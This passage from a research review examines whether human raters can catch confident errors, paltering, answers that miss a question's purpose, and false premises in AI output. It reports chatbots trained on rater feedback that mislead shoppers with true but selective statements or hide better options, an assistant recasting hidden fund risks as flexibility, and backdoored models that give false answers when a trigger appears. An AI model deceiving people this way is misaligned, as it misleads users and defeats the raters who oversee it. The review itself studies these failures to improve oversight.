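Raters could learn to spot wrong answers if those answers looked different from right ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested whether they do, using the on-device model described earlier, which has about 3 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. The researchers took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, 858 of them right and 2,161 wrong. They then trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence.

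The classifier scored 0.55 on the same kind of scale, where 0.5 is chance, and a more flexible version scored 0.57. The researchers had decided in advance that any score below 0.60 would be of no practical use.

No people took part in this test, so it doesn't measure human detection. The classifier looked only at surface features, while a person who knows the subject can judge what an answer claims. Short answers also leave little room for differences in style that could reveal an error. On the same test, the errors of three other small models were about as hard to spot or somewhat easier, with scores from 0.54 to 0.64.

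In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model) or a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's full default explanation. The participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.59 to 0.60.

The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. Those probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. They therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations passed very little of it on to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident in the models.

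Most participants didn't know the subjects well, and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up. The scores therefore show how well people could judge an answer just by reading it, and raters who check facts could do better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not measurably better at judging the answers.

### When is it reasonable to trust confidence?

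Trusting a confident answer is reasonable if the source is usually right when it sounds sure. People can learn whether it is if they find out which answers were right. In further rounds of the trivia game, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed players Marvin's full answers and gave them feedback after each decision. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got none for looking the answer up.

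One group played with a version of Marvin that sounded certain only when it was right and doubtful only when it was wrong. These players made the correct decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds, even though they probably knew few of the capitals. After about 20 rounds, they relied on almost every confident answer and almost no doubtful ones.

For a second group, the first 20 rounds included five wrong answers that Marvin gave with certainty. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again, but these players still made the correct decision only 86% of the time. A third group instead saw five right answers that sounded doubtful, and reached 98% in the later rounds. A few confident errors seem to do more lasting damage than a few unnecessary hedges. (Each group had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring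 fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, so all of these figures are probably somewhat flattering.)

Real models could be made more like the first version of Marvin by matching their wording to their internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing the experiment with nine styles of explanation, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. However, the researchers simulated this from existing responses and did not test how people would react to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

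Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate in these cases. They could tell that the model was unsure, but they didn't know the right answer either. That matters less for a rater, who can flag a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one.

Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence also can't expose an error when that confidence is high, because the answer would still sound confident. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true.

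Raters are in a worse position than the players in the trivia game because they may never find out that an answer they approved was false. Without that feedback, they can't learn how far to trust the model's tone. Unlike users, they also have the job of catching errors. If a model's confident answers are usually right, a user may do well enough by following all of them, but a rater who approves all of them misses every one that is wrong.

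## Can raters spot an answer whose statements are true but which misleads?

A rater who checks every statement in an answer can still miss paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the "active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from staying silent while someone still believes something false.

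One of their examples is a company whose sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. If a customer asks about next year, the owner could lie and predict growth, or palter by replying that sales have grown consistently for ten years. The customer assumes that this reply answers the question and concludes that growth will continue. In Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers says paltering has the same effect as lying, although people who palter may feel less deceptive.

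### Why checking each sentence isn't enough

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give the example of an AI assistant selling an investment fund. It tells a customer that "historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the high risks. A rater can look up the returns and confirm that the sentence is true, but the answer contains no statement about risk for the rater to check.

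Suppose two funds have each returned 12% a year for five years. One holds a broad mix of shares. The other uses borrowed money to bet on a few companies, and could lose most of its investors' money in a bad month. The assistant's sentence is true of both funds but misleading only about the second. A rater who sees only the sentence has to give the same verdict in both cases, however carefully they read it, so they will either miss the paltering about the second fund or penalize a reasonable description of the first.

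To do better, the rater has to notice that the answer doesn't mention risk, find out how risky the fund is, and decide whether that would matter to the customer. This is a simple case of the problem that arises in theory when raters see only part of the situation.

Developers could tell raters to reject any answer about an investment that doesn't discuss risk. To pass, the assistant would have to disclose the danger or make a false statement, which a rater could check. But this works only for omissions that someone has thought of in advance. In the example of the house with sinking foundations, someone would have had to write a rule requiring answers about houses to discuss foundations.

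Asking a direct question can also help. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation experiment about the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers were much more likely to be honest when buyers asked a direct question, and buyers who didn't ask one never heard about the fault. Raters usually can't ask questions because they are judging a finished answer.

Even a direct question may get an evasive reply. In one of Liang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer says they assume the fund's risks aren't a concern. The assistant, whose hidden instructions describe high risks and opaque strategies, replies that every investment carries some risk and presents the lack of transparency as a source of flexibility. An attentive rater could object without further information, because the reply mentions the problem and makes it sound like an advantage.

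### Recognizing paltering when the facts are known

People can understand the difference between paltering and lying. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 Mechanical Turk workers definitions of paltering, lying and passive omission, then asked them to classify nine deceptive acts. In one example, the seller of a used car was asked whether it had ever had problems. The car had twice failed to start in the past year, but the seller mentioned only that it had recently started without trouble in very cold weather.

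Participants correctly classified an average of 2.58 of the three cases of paltering and 2.65 of the three lies. Guessing would have averaged one out of three. But participants knew the true facts and that every case was deceptive, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the deception themselves.

(One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say that she wasn't involved in collecting the data for this experiment. The fourth didn't know.)

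### Judging without the missing facts

Liang and colleagues tested people who saw only the conversation. They built a set of 2,400 scenarios in which an AI assistant recommends a product or gives advice, sometimes while having information that the user doesn't. They sampled 30 of these scenarios and recruited 1,200 people through Prolific.

Each participant read the definition of one type of misleading language, then said whether a single reply contained it. The four types were paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric (flowery language without substance) and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some experts"). Ten people judged each reply for each type. They saw the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the hidden instructions, from which they might have learned what the reply left out. The median participant took about five minutes, including writing a short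 explanation.

The researchers also had a language model, o3-mini, judge the replies. In a second study, 300 people saw o3-mini's verdicts and reasoning, then said whether they agreed.

| Type | Agreement between people (alpha) | AI judge matched the majority | People who agreed after reading the AI's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 92% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 89% |
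| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 96% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 90% |

The first column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much people agree beyond chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random verdicts would give. The alpha of 0.11 for paltering means people disagreed about it 89% as often as they would have by chance.

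That is very low agreement, but it doesn't measure how accurate people were. Suppose half of the replies palter and each person, judging independently, is right two-thirds of the time. Two people are both right on 4/9 of the replies and both wrong on 1/9, so they disagree on the remaining 4/9, or 44.4%. Chance would produce 50% disagreement, which gives an alpha of 0.11. If each person were instead wrong two-thirds of the time, they would disagree just as often, and alpha would still be 0.11.

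Low agreement does limit accuracy, because when two people give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. In the hypothetical example, where half of all verdicts are "paltering", people who disagree this often can't be right more than two-thirds of the time on average. A developer who collected one verdict per answer would get many wrong labels, even in the best case.

The study doesn't establish how often people detected paltering, or how close they came to that ceiling, because it had no gold labels to score them against. The researchers used the majority verdict as the standard for testing the AI judge.

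They also don't show that missing facts caused the disagreement. Unverified claims and weasel words appear in the reply itself, yet people agreed little more about unverified claims and even less about weasel words. Weasel words were very common in these replies, which probably lowered their alpha by making chance agreement high. With only 30 replies, the difference between 0.11 and 0.18 could also be due to chance. People may have had different ideas of what counts as misleading. Showing the hidden instructions to half of the participants would have helped separate these explanations.

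### Agreeing with an AI's explanation

People seemed to agree with one another much more in the second study, where ten people considered the AI judge's verdicts on each of 30 scenarios. On paltering, 92% of individual responses agreed with the judge, and a majority agreed with it in all 30 scenarios. In the first study, where people hadn't seen the judge's reasoning, the majority matched its verdict in only 21 of 30.

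The reasoning may have pointed out problems that people had overlooked. But people may also have accepted a verdict because it was already in front of them, a bias known as anchoring. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring probably influenced the results and the second study can't show whether people would have reached the same verdicts on their own. A stronger test would include some wrong verdicts with plausible explanations, to see how often people rejected them.

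### Annotators with more preparation

Asad and colleagues gave people more help in a labeling task with 22 student volunteers, separate from the comparison in which readers chose the more committed of two deceptive answers 78% of the time. The students first completed two tutorials. Their instructions defined an answer as deceptive if it left readers with a false or misleading impression, even if its statements were technically true. This included omitting information that would change how a reader understood the answer. The students also learned not to guess at the model's intentions, and they could answer "unclear".

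Asad and colleagues found that their automatic monitor matched the students' majority verdict on about 89% of 231 responses, after they excluded those labeled unclear. They used this comparison to check the monitor, so the 89% doesn't measure how well the students agreed with each other and can't be compared with the alpha of 0.11. The nearest equivalent in Liang and colleagues' study is the 70% match between their AI judge and the majority on paltering.

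The tutorials and the clearer definition may have contributed to the higher figure, but the students, unlike ordinary raters, could also read the model's private reasoning, which sometimes reveals a plan to mislead. The monitor saw the same reasoning and a reference answer. The students were also looking for plain falsehoods as well as paltering. Their results therefore don't show that training would let people detect paltering from the finished answer alone.

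### Ratings before and after the outcome

People who can't see what an answer leaves out may still notice the consequences. The same research group tested this in a shopping experiment with 200 participants (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *RLHS*). Each participant got a requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price to a chatbot, which gave replies the researchers had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

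After this first rating, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, while people who hadn't bought anything learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, which the researchers call the RLHF model. The others used one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Both chatbots started from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

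| Measure | RLHF model | Model trained with simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

True utility measures how well the participant's choice served them. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores -1, and buying nothing scores 0. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,800 for a suitable TV when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,500 scores 0.83.

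Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served them much better. A developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the RLHF model, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility.

Learning the outcome changed participants' view of the RLHF model but barely changed the other model's average. Rogers and colleagues found a similar effect in negotiation. Once people learned that someone had misled them, they judged paltering (misleading with true statements) about as harshly as lying.

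Participants couldn't see the product features or look them up elsewhere, so their first ratings don't show how often people would notice misleading advice if they could check it. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, each with prepared replies. Testing more people on the same replies would make the average ratings more precise but wouldn't show how well the result applies to other conversations.

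### Paltering in the shopping chatbot

The lower ratings weren't all due to paltering, since the RLHF model sometimes made false claims, such as saying a TV could play 3D movies when the model's information didn't specify this. *Machine Bullshit* used its AI judge to look for paltering separately, in a version of the same shopping setting.

One of their examples concerns a customer who wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. The chatbot's information lists two models with the filter, the cheaper of them at $302. A third model costs $268, but its filter type is unspecified. Before RLHF, the chatbot recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the third as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and described it as corded and bagless. It didn't mention that the filter type was unknown, or that the $302 model definitely had the right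 filter. (The chatbot also called the $268 model popular, which nothing in its information supported, so this wasn't pure paltering.)

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each type of misleading language reduced true utility, holding the other types constant. Paltering was associated with a reduction of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. The reduction for unverified claims stayed roughly the same, at 0.58 and 0.53. In this setting, paltering became the most harmful of the four types, and it is also one of the hardest for a customer to check.

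These estimates depend on the AI judge's labels, which matched the human majority on only 70% of replies when the judge was looking for paltering. The shoppers may also have been simulated, as they were in most of this group's experiments.

### How training with simulated outcomes works

No person provided the feedback that trained either chatbot in the shopping study. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customers and the raters, so "RLHF" here means training on an AI's imitation of human feedback. The procedure had four steps:

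1. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two stores about three products and had one required feature in mind.
2. It chose a product or left without buying.
3. For the model trained with hindsight, the simulator then revealed whether the chosen product had the required feature. The RLHF model's training skipped this step.
4. The simulated customer said which store's service was more satisfactory, and these preferences trained the chatbot.

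The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. To check the simulated feedback, they asked 300 people to compare chatbots in ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. The AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten matches can't rule out a substantial error rate, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

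Hindsight helps because it separates the outcome from the chatbot's description of it. Right after a conversation, a customer's satisfaction depends partly on what they expect from the product. A chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating or leaving out bad news, but it can't change whether the product has a given feature. Even an imperfect simulation of the outcome can help, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

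Liang and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, and measuring its usefulness to simulated customers. Average utility was -0.71 after training on immediate feedback and 0.18 after training with outcomes from the large simulator. It was still 0.12 when the much weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself.

### Where delayed feedback can help

Delayed feedback is most promising when the outcome arrives soon, the user can recognize it, and it clearly follows from the answer. For example, a customer can find out whether a TV has 8K resolution, and a programmer can see whether a fix stops a crash. In such cases, developers could ask for a rating later instead of at the end of the conversation, or simulate the outcome, as in the shopping experiment.

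But people usually see only the outcome of the choice they made. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer would have found that the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. The researchers suggest that this kind of training may still encourage a chatbot to hide information about the other options. In simulations, a version that revealed more information about the products improved the results further.

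Similarly, someone who buys nothing because a chatbot wrongly told them that no product was suitable may never discover the mistake. In the human experiment, non-buyers received no further information before giving their second rating.

A good outcome can also mislead raters. Suppose the investment fund has a 5% chance each year of losing most of its investors' money. If developers asked customers for a rating after one year, there would be a 95% chance that the loss hadn't happened yet. Customers might then rate the assistant that hid the risk higher than one that had honestly talked them out of investing.

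A simulation could include the possible loss only if the simulator was given information about it. In the shopping experiments, the relevant features were already on record. If a developer has equally good records of a fund's risks, showing them to the raters may be simpler than simulating what happens to the investors. If nobody has identified the risks, the simulation could leave them out, and the raters would miss them too.

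Other answers have consequences that are hard to trace. A patient who hears only about a treatment's benefits may recover for unrelated reasons, or suffer a side effect years later without connecting it to the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of cause and effect. Someone who reads a one-sided account of a historical event may never act on it, so no later outcome would prompt them to change their rating.

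## Can raters tell when an answer fits the words of a question but not its purpose?

A rater can know every relevant fact and still not know why someone asked a question. In conversation, people often work this out from the situation. The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation* explains that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, and use that assumption to infer what the speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver hasn't asked for anything, but the passer-by understands that the driver needs petrol. The driver assumes that the garage is open. If the passer-by knows it is closed, the reply is true but doesn't help the driver.

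A paid rater sees only the text, which may not show what the person needs the answer for. Suppose someone asks a model, "How do I make my spreadsheet show prices to two decimal places?" and the model explains how to change the number format. That is enough for someone tidying up a price list, but not for someone preparing invoices, because changing the format only hides the extra digits. Three charges of $3.333 would each appear as $3.33 and their total as $10.00, but a customer adding up the lines would get $9.99. The person preparing invoices needs a function that rounds each charge before the spreadsheet adds them.

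Suppose 70 out of 100 people who ask this question have a price list and 30 have invoices. Sensible raters will all assume the more common purpose and approve the formatting answer. They will be wrong about 30 of the askers, and hiring more raters won't change that. An answer that covered both cases, or asked which one applied, would serve everyone, but most people would have to read or type something they didn't need.

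### What raters are told about intent

InstructGPT's guidelines largely leave raters to judge whether an answer fits the purpose of a question. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers to the question the user meant to ask. They also said that a helpful answer asks for clarification if an instruction is too confusing and doesn't assume context the user didn't give. For example, if someone wants a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't invent the detail that they are busy now but free next weekend. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

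None of this settles the spreadsheet case. The question isn't confusing, so it doesn't call for clarification, and assuming that the user has invoices would add context that the user didn't give. Raters also gain little by imagining themselves as the customer, because they would have to imagine the customer's purpose too.

Ouyang and colleagues' raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts, but that counts only the prompts where they noticed a problem. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used three language models to check for missing context in 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test models. All three models labeled 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context. The two figures come from different prompts and criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much raters missed. But it suggests that many questions look clear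 to readers who don't consider who wrote them and why.

### Why there are so few direct measurements

Researchers have done much less to measure how often raters notice that an answer misses a question's purpose than how often they notice factual errors. The gold label for a factual question can come from an encyclopedia or a panel of experts, but the gold label for a question's purpose has to come from the person who asked it.

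In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease had people supply queries from their own recent searches, then compared their judgements of the results with those of people who hadn't written the queries. Outside assessors can agree with each other about what a query is for and still disagree with the searcher. Researchers could adapt this design to measure a detection rate for chatbots. They could ask people to record what they needed from an answer, then count how often raters flag the answers that the askers say missed the point.

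Asking raters whether an answer met the user's need may not be enough. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied outsiders' ratings of written conversations with recommendation chatbots in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* Ratings of many supposedly separate qualities largely reflected a single overall impression, a pattern known as the halo effect. A rater who likes an answer may therefore say it met the user's need without thinking about what the need was.

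### Giving raters the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when raters do know something about the asker. One of their examples is the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness looks fine until the rater learns that the asker has high blood pressure.

The researchers had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each query, with possible answers, to serve as context about the asker's situation. When 251 people checked a sample, they considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic. Other people, recruited through Prolific, then compared answers from three pairs of models, with three people judging each comparison. In one condition neither the models nor the raters saw this context, in another only the raters saw it, and in the last the models also saw it before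 answering.

The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the most common verdict, counting ties, and the model that won more comparisons.

| Models compared | No context | Raters see context | Raters and models see context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73%, Gemini | 77%, Gemini | 76%, GPT-4o |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 68%, Claude | 73%, Claude | 77%, Claude |
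| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 74%, Jamba | 75%, Jamba | 76%, Gemma |

Raters would score high on this measure by chance alone. Three raters choosing randomly between two answers would average 75%, because they would all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. If they could also choose a tie, they would average 63%. Agreement without context may therefore have been little better than chance. Agreement was higher with context in all six comparisons, but the increase was statistically significant only for Claude and Llama when the models also saw the context.

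Showing context only to the raters never changed which model people preferred. The winner changed for two pairs when the models saw it too, but by then the raters were judging different answers. Those reversals show that some models used the context better than others, and don't show that the raters' original choices were mistaken. (AI judges were more sensitive: their preferred model changed for all three pairs when only the judges saw the context, although one of those pairs had been almost level.)

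Raters who saw context were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify their choice by surface features such as style, tone or length. But these raters had to mark whether each answer met every condition in the context before they chose. This checklist might have drawn their attention to content even if the conditions had been less important.

The experiment shows that raters can make some use of information about an asker. But the contexts were invented and no real asker said which answer was better, so the experiment doesn't show how often raters guess wrong without that information.

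A rater may also share the assumptions built into an answer. In a separate test, an AI judge rated GPT-4o's ordinary answers as better suited to Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users than to others. Human ratings correlated only weakly with the judge's for income (0.28) and moderately for culture (0.53) and age (0.65), so the pattern is tentative. If the pattern is real, a rater from a favored group would have little reason to notice that an answer didn't suit someone else.

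### When the user says what went wrong

Users can supply the missing context by complaining. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched real conversations for feedback and found people repeating or rephrasing a request because the model hadn't addressed it, which is a very direct sign of a missed purpose. But they set aside personal complaints, such as the one about the vegan recipe, and so removed much of the evidence about missed purposes. The remaining feedback shows how useful complaints are for fixing problems that would matter to anyone.

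For a controlled test, they took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming and maths. They had another model damage each answer in four ways:

- swapping a cause and its effect;
- deleting an essential detail;
- replacing a key name, number or software library with a related but wrong one;
- reversing the logic, for instance by telling someone to continue an installation only if they are *not* an administrator.

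Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong.

Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, either on their own or with a simulated user's complaint that explained the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% without the complaint and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired under half without it and about 80% with it. Even a blunt reply such as "Nope" raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

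A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. Among Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the one written without the complaint 38% of the time and the one written with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Both revisions had often fixed the problem, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake. But in the 205 cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed it, the judge chose that revision just 55% of the time. It did better with Qwen3-8B's revisions, choosing correctly in 81% of 574 such cases.

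Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that stylistic polish distracted the judge. Models that saw the complaint focused more of their changes on content, while models that didn't see it made more changes to things like tone and formatting. When the judge compared the original answers with damaged versions that were otherwise nearly identical, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time, so it could usually recognize the damage.

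The judge may also have missed the same kinds of errors as the other models. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on problems Gemini itself had fixed unaided, but 72% of the time on those it had fixed only with the complaint. A model that can't find an error without help is apparently also worse at recognizing when another model has fixed it.

The judge did even worse with complaints from real conversations, choosing the successful revision of Gemini 3 Flash's answers in only 34% of 215 cases. This figure is less reliable because it depends on the same automatic verdicts that agreed only weakly with human annotators.

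The experiment doesn't show whether people would choose better than the AI judge. The researchers tried a small version with human judges and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and covered many specialist topics.

### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something false, and an answer can fit the wording of such a question without correcting the asker's mistake. To catch this, a rater mainly needs to know about the subject rather than the asker. Under InstructGPT's guidelines, if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should refute the premise rather than say that the reason is unclear.

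Even people who know the relevant fact often miss a false premise. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Participants answered 52.3% of the questions with a false premise as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the correct facts. When they instead judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, they still missed the error in 26.5% of them.

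The wording of the question may be part of the reason. According to *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, people pay less attention to the name because the question presupposes that Moses took the animals and asks only how many. The similarity between Moses and Noah also matters. Both are biblical figures, and the illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead.

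Speckmann and Unkelbach made the false premises easier to report. They gave 200 people online 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form." Participants chose that option for only about a third of the distorted questions and about 2% of the sound ones. They gave the illusory answer to 53% of the distorted questions. The figure was still 52% when the analysis included only facts they could recall when asked directly afterwards.

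Paying people to be careful barely helped. In two further experiments with 613 students, some gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They gave the illusory answer to 39% of distorted questions, compared with 45% among students without this incentive. But they didn't identify significantly more of the false premises, and mostly just chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing.

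All of these participants had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable, so people without a warning would probably miss more of them. Making people more suspicious can also cause other errors. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, a hard-to-read font helped people notice false premises but made them less likely to answer sound questions correctly.

The participants were answering questions themselves, while raters judge answers that someone else has written. The error could be easier to notice when a rater compares two answers and one points out that it was Noah. If both say "two", nothing alerts the rater to the problem, and the answers may even make the question seem more reasonable.

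People recognize a correction much more easily when they already know that the premise is false. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can process images on conversations in which the user repeatedly misdescribes something in a picture, such as calling a train a bus. Two expert annotators from the research team independently marked whether each of 360 replies corrected the mistake. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

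That kappa is far higher than the alpha of 0.11 for paltering, but the task was far easier. The team had planted the mistakes, so the annotators only had to check whether a reply rejected or corrected a premise already identified as false. Two AI detectors agreed with them almost as closely (0.83 to 0.86) without seeing the pictures, because they were given the correct version of each question. The high kappa therefore shows that people can reliably recognize a correction, but not that they would notice a missing one without being told which premise was false.

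An answer can leave a user's mistake uncorrected and still serve the user's purpose. In one conversation, the user asked which way a "sedan" was facing, although the picture showed a pickup truck, and GPT-5.4 replied, "Toward the left." That would be enough for someone who only wanted to know the direction, but not for someone describing the vehicle in an insurance claim. Ma and colleagues don't count such replies as errors because their measure can't distinguish harmless cooperation from a failure to notice the mistake.

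## How much do time, expertise and extra raters help?

Raters can miss an error because they don't know the subject, don't have time to check, haven't been asked or paid to check, or share the false belief behind the answer. Hiring specialists helps with the first problem, and longer deadlines and better instructions can help with the next two. Adding raters helps when they make different mistakes, but it can make things worse when most of them make the same one.

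### Knowing the subject

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, allows a direct comparison between experts and capable outsiders. Specialists aimed to write questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled people from other fields. These outsiders could search the web, were offered large bonuses for right answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question. The specialists chose the official answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. Guessing would have scored 25%.

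The non-experts in GPQA had time, a search engine and a financial incentive, but did only slightly better than chance. However, GPQA's questions are unusually hard to look up, and answering a question is a different task from judging someone else's answer.

The specialists' 65% is also lower than one might expect. In about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the official answer, they later described a mistake they had made. The remaining disagreements could come from mistakes they never recognized or from faulty questions.

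In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts judge a collection of long answers and arguments, some sound and some flawed. They used expert reviews to label the errors, then compared the labels with the verdicts of another expert or, for surgery, the majority verdict of three. The table gives the results for five kinds of material, including arguments about grammar in Lojban, an artificial language.

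| Material | Flawed items | Flawed items flagged | Sound items approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 160 | 44% | 92% |
| Legal arguments, judged by sentence | 196 | 82% | 96% |
| Arguments about Lojban, judged by sentence | 98 | 87% | 99% |
| Arguments about surgery, judged by sentence | 39 | 90% | 92% |
| Short computer programs | 317 | 98% | 99% |

Apart from the medical exam answers, these detection rates are much higher than most of those for non-experts. But the rates in the three rows about sentences are probably inflated, because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which the original reviewers had disagreed. Those were 16–20% of the total and presumably the hardest to judge.

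The clinicians who judged the medical exam answers missed more than half of the flawed ones. The researchers had picked questions that were hard for the version of GPT-4 that wrote the answers, so about 80% of its answers disagreed with the official key. Its mistakes on such questions may be unusually persuasive. Most of the clinicians trained in the UK, while the exam follows US practice, so some of the apparent misses may be differences in medical opinion.

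Raters can flag a flawed answer without identifying its error. An AI model compared the clinicians' explanations with the reference explanations and judged that they named the same error in only 34% of 125 flawed medical answers. For the legal sentences, the figure was 59%. Some of these mismatches may be differences in wording or emphasis, but in others the rater could have rejected the answer by luck.

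Errors are especially easy to miss when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues had pairs of programmers read arguments about whether a program worked. For 323 of 648 programs, at least one programmer found a problem in an argument with the correct verdict, but in most of these cases only one of the two noticed it.

Raters who lack specialist knowledge can also reject good work. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI-written proofs in research-level mathematics, several people independently graded the answers to 18 of the questions. Some of the extra graders marked a proof as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. The main graders knew each question's subject better, so they were less likely to make this mistake.

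### How long checking takes

To label the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians with web access answered each question themselves and evaluated the model's answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, but each clinician matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time.

Grading proofs is also slow. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours in total grading AI-written solutions to university-level problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The experts were matched to problems in the areas where they publish, with two assigned to each problem whenever possible. A third expert settled disagreements.

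Training data for a chatbot is usually much larger. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. At 29 minutes per comparison, that would have taken about 57,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 30 people. At almost $100 an hour, roughly what GPQA's creators paid their experts, it would have cost about $5.7 million.

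A large developer could afford that, but it would also have to find specialists in every subject people ask about, and many of those specialists already have good jobs. It could save a lot of money by keeping them for difficult questions, since a simple answer, such as a pancake recipe, doesn't take half an hour to check. But it would then need a way to tell which questions are difficult, and a false answer that sounds right may not seem to need checking.

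Raters may also use less time than they are given. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) asked two psychology PhD students to look for factual errors in 300 definitions of scientific terms written by language models. The researchers told them to search the internet when they didn't know whether a definition was accurate, and paid them for an estimated six hours of work. The students reported finishing in about three hours, an average of about 36 seconds per definition, including any searches.

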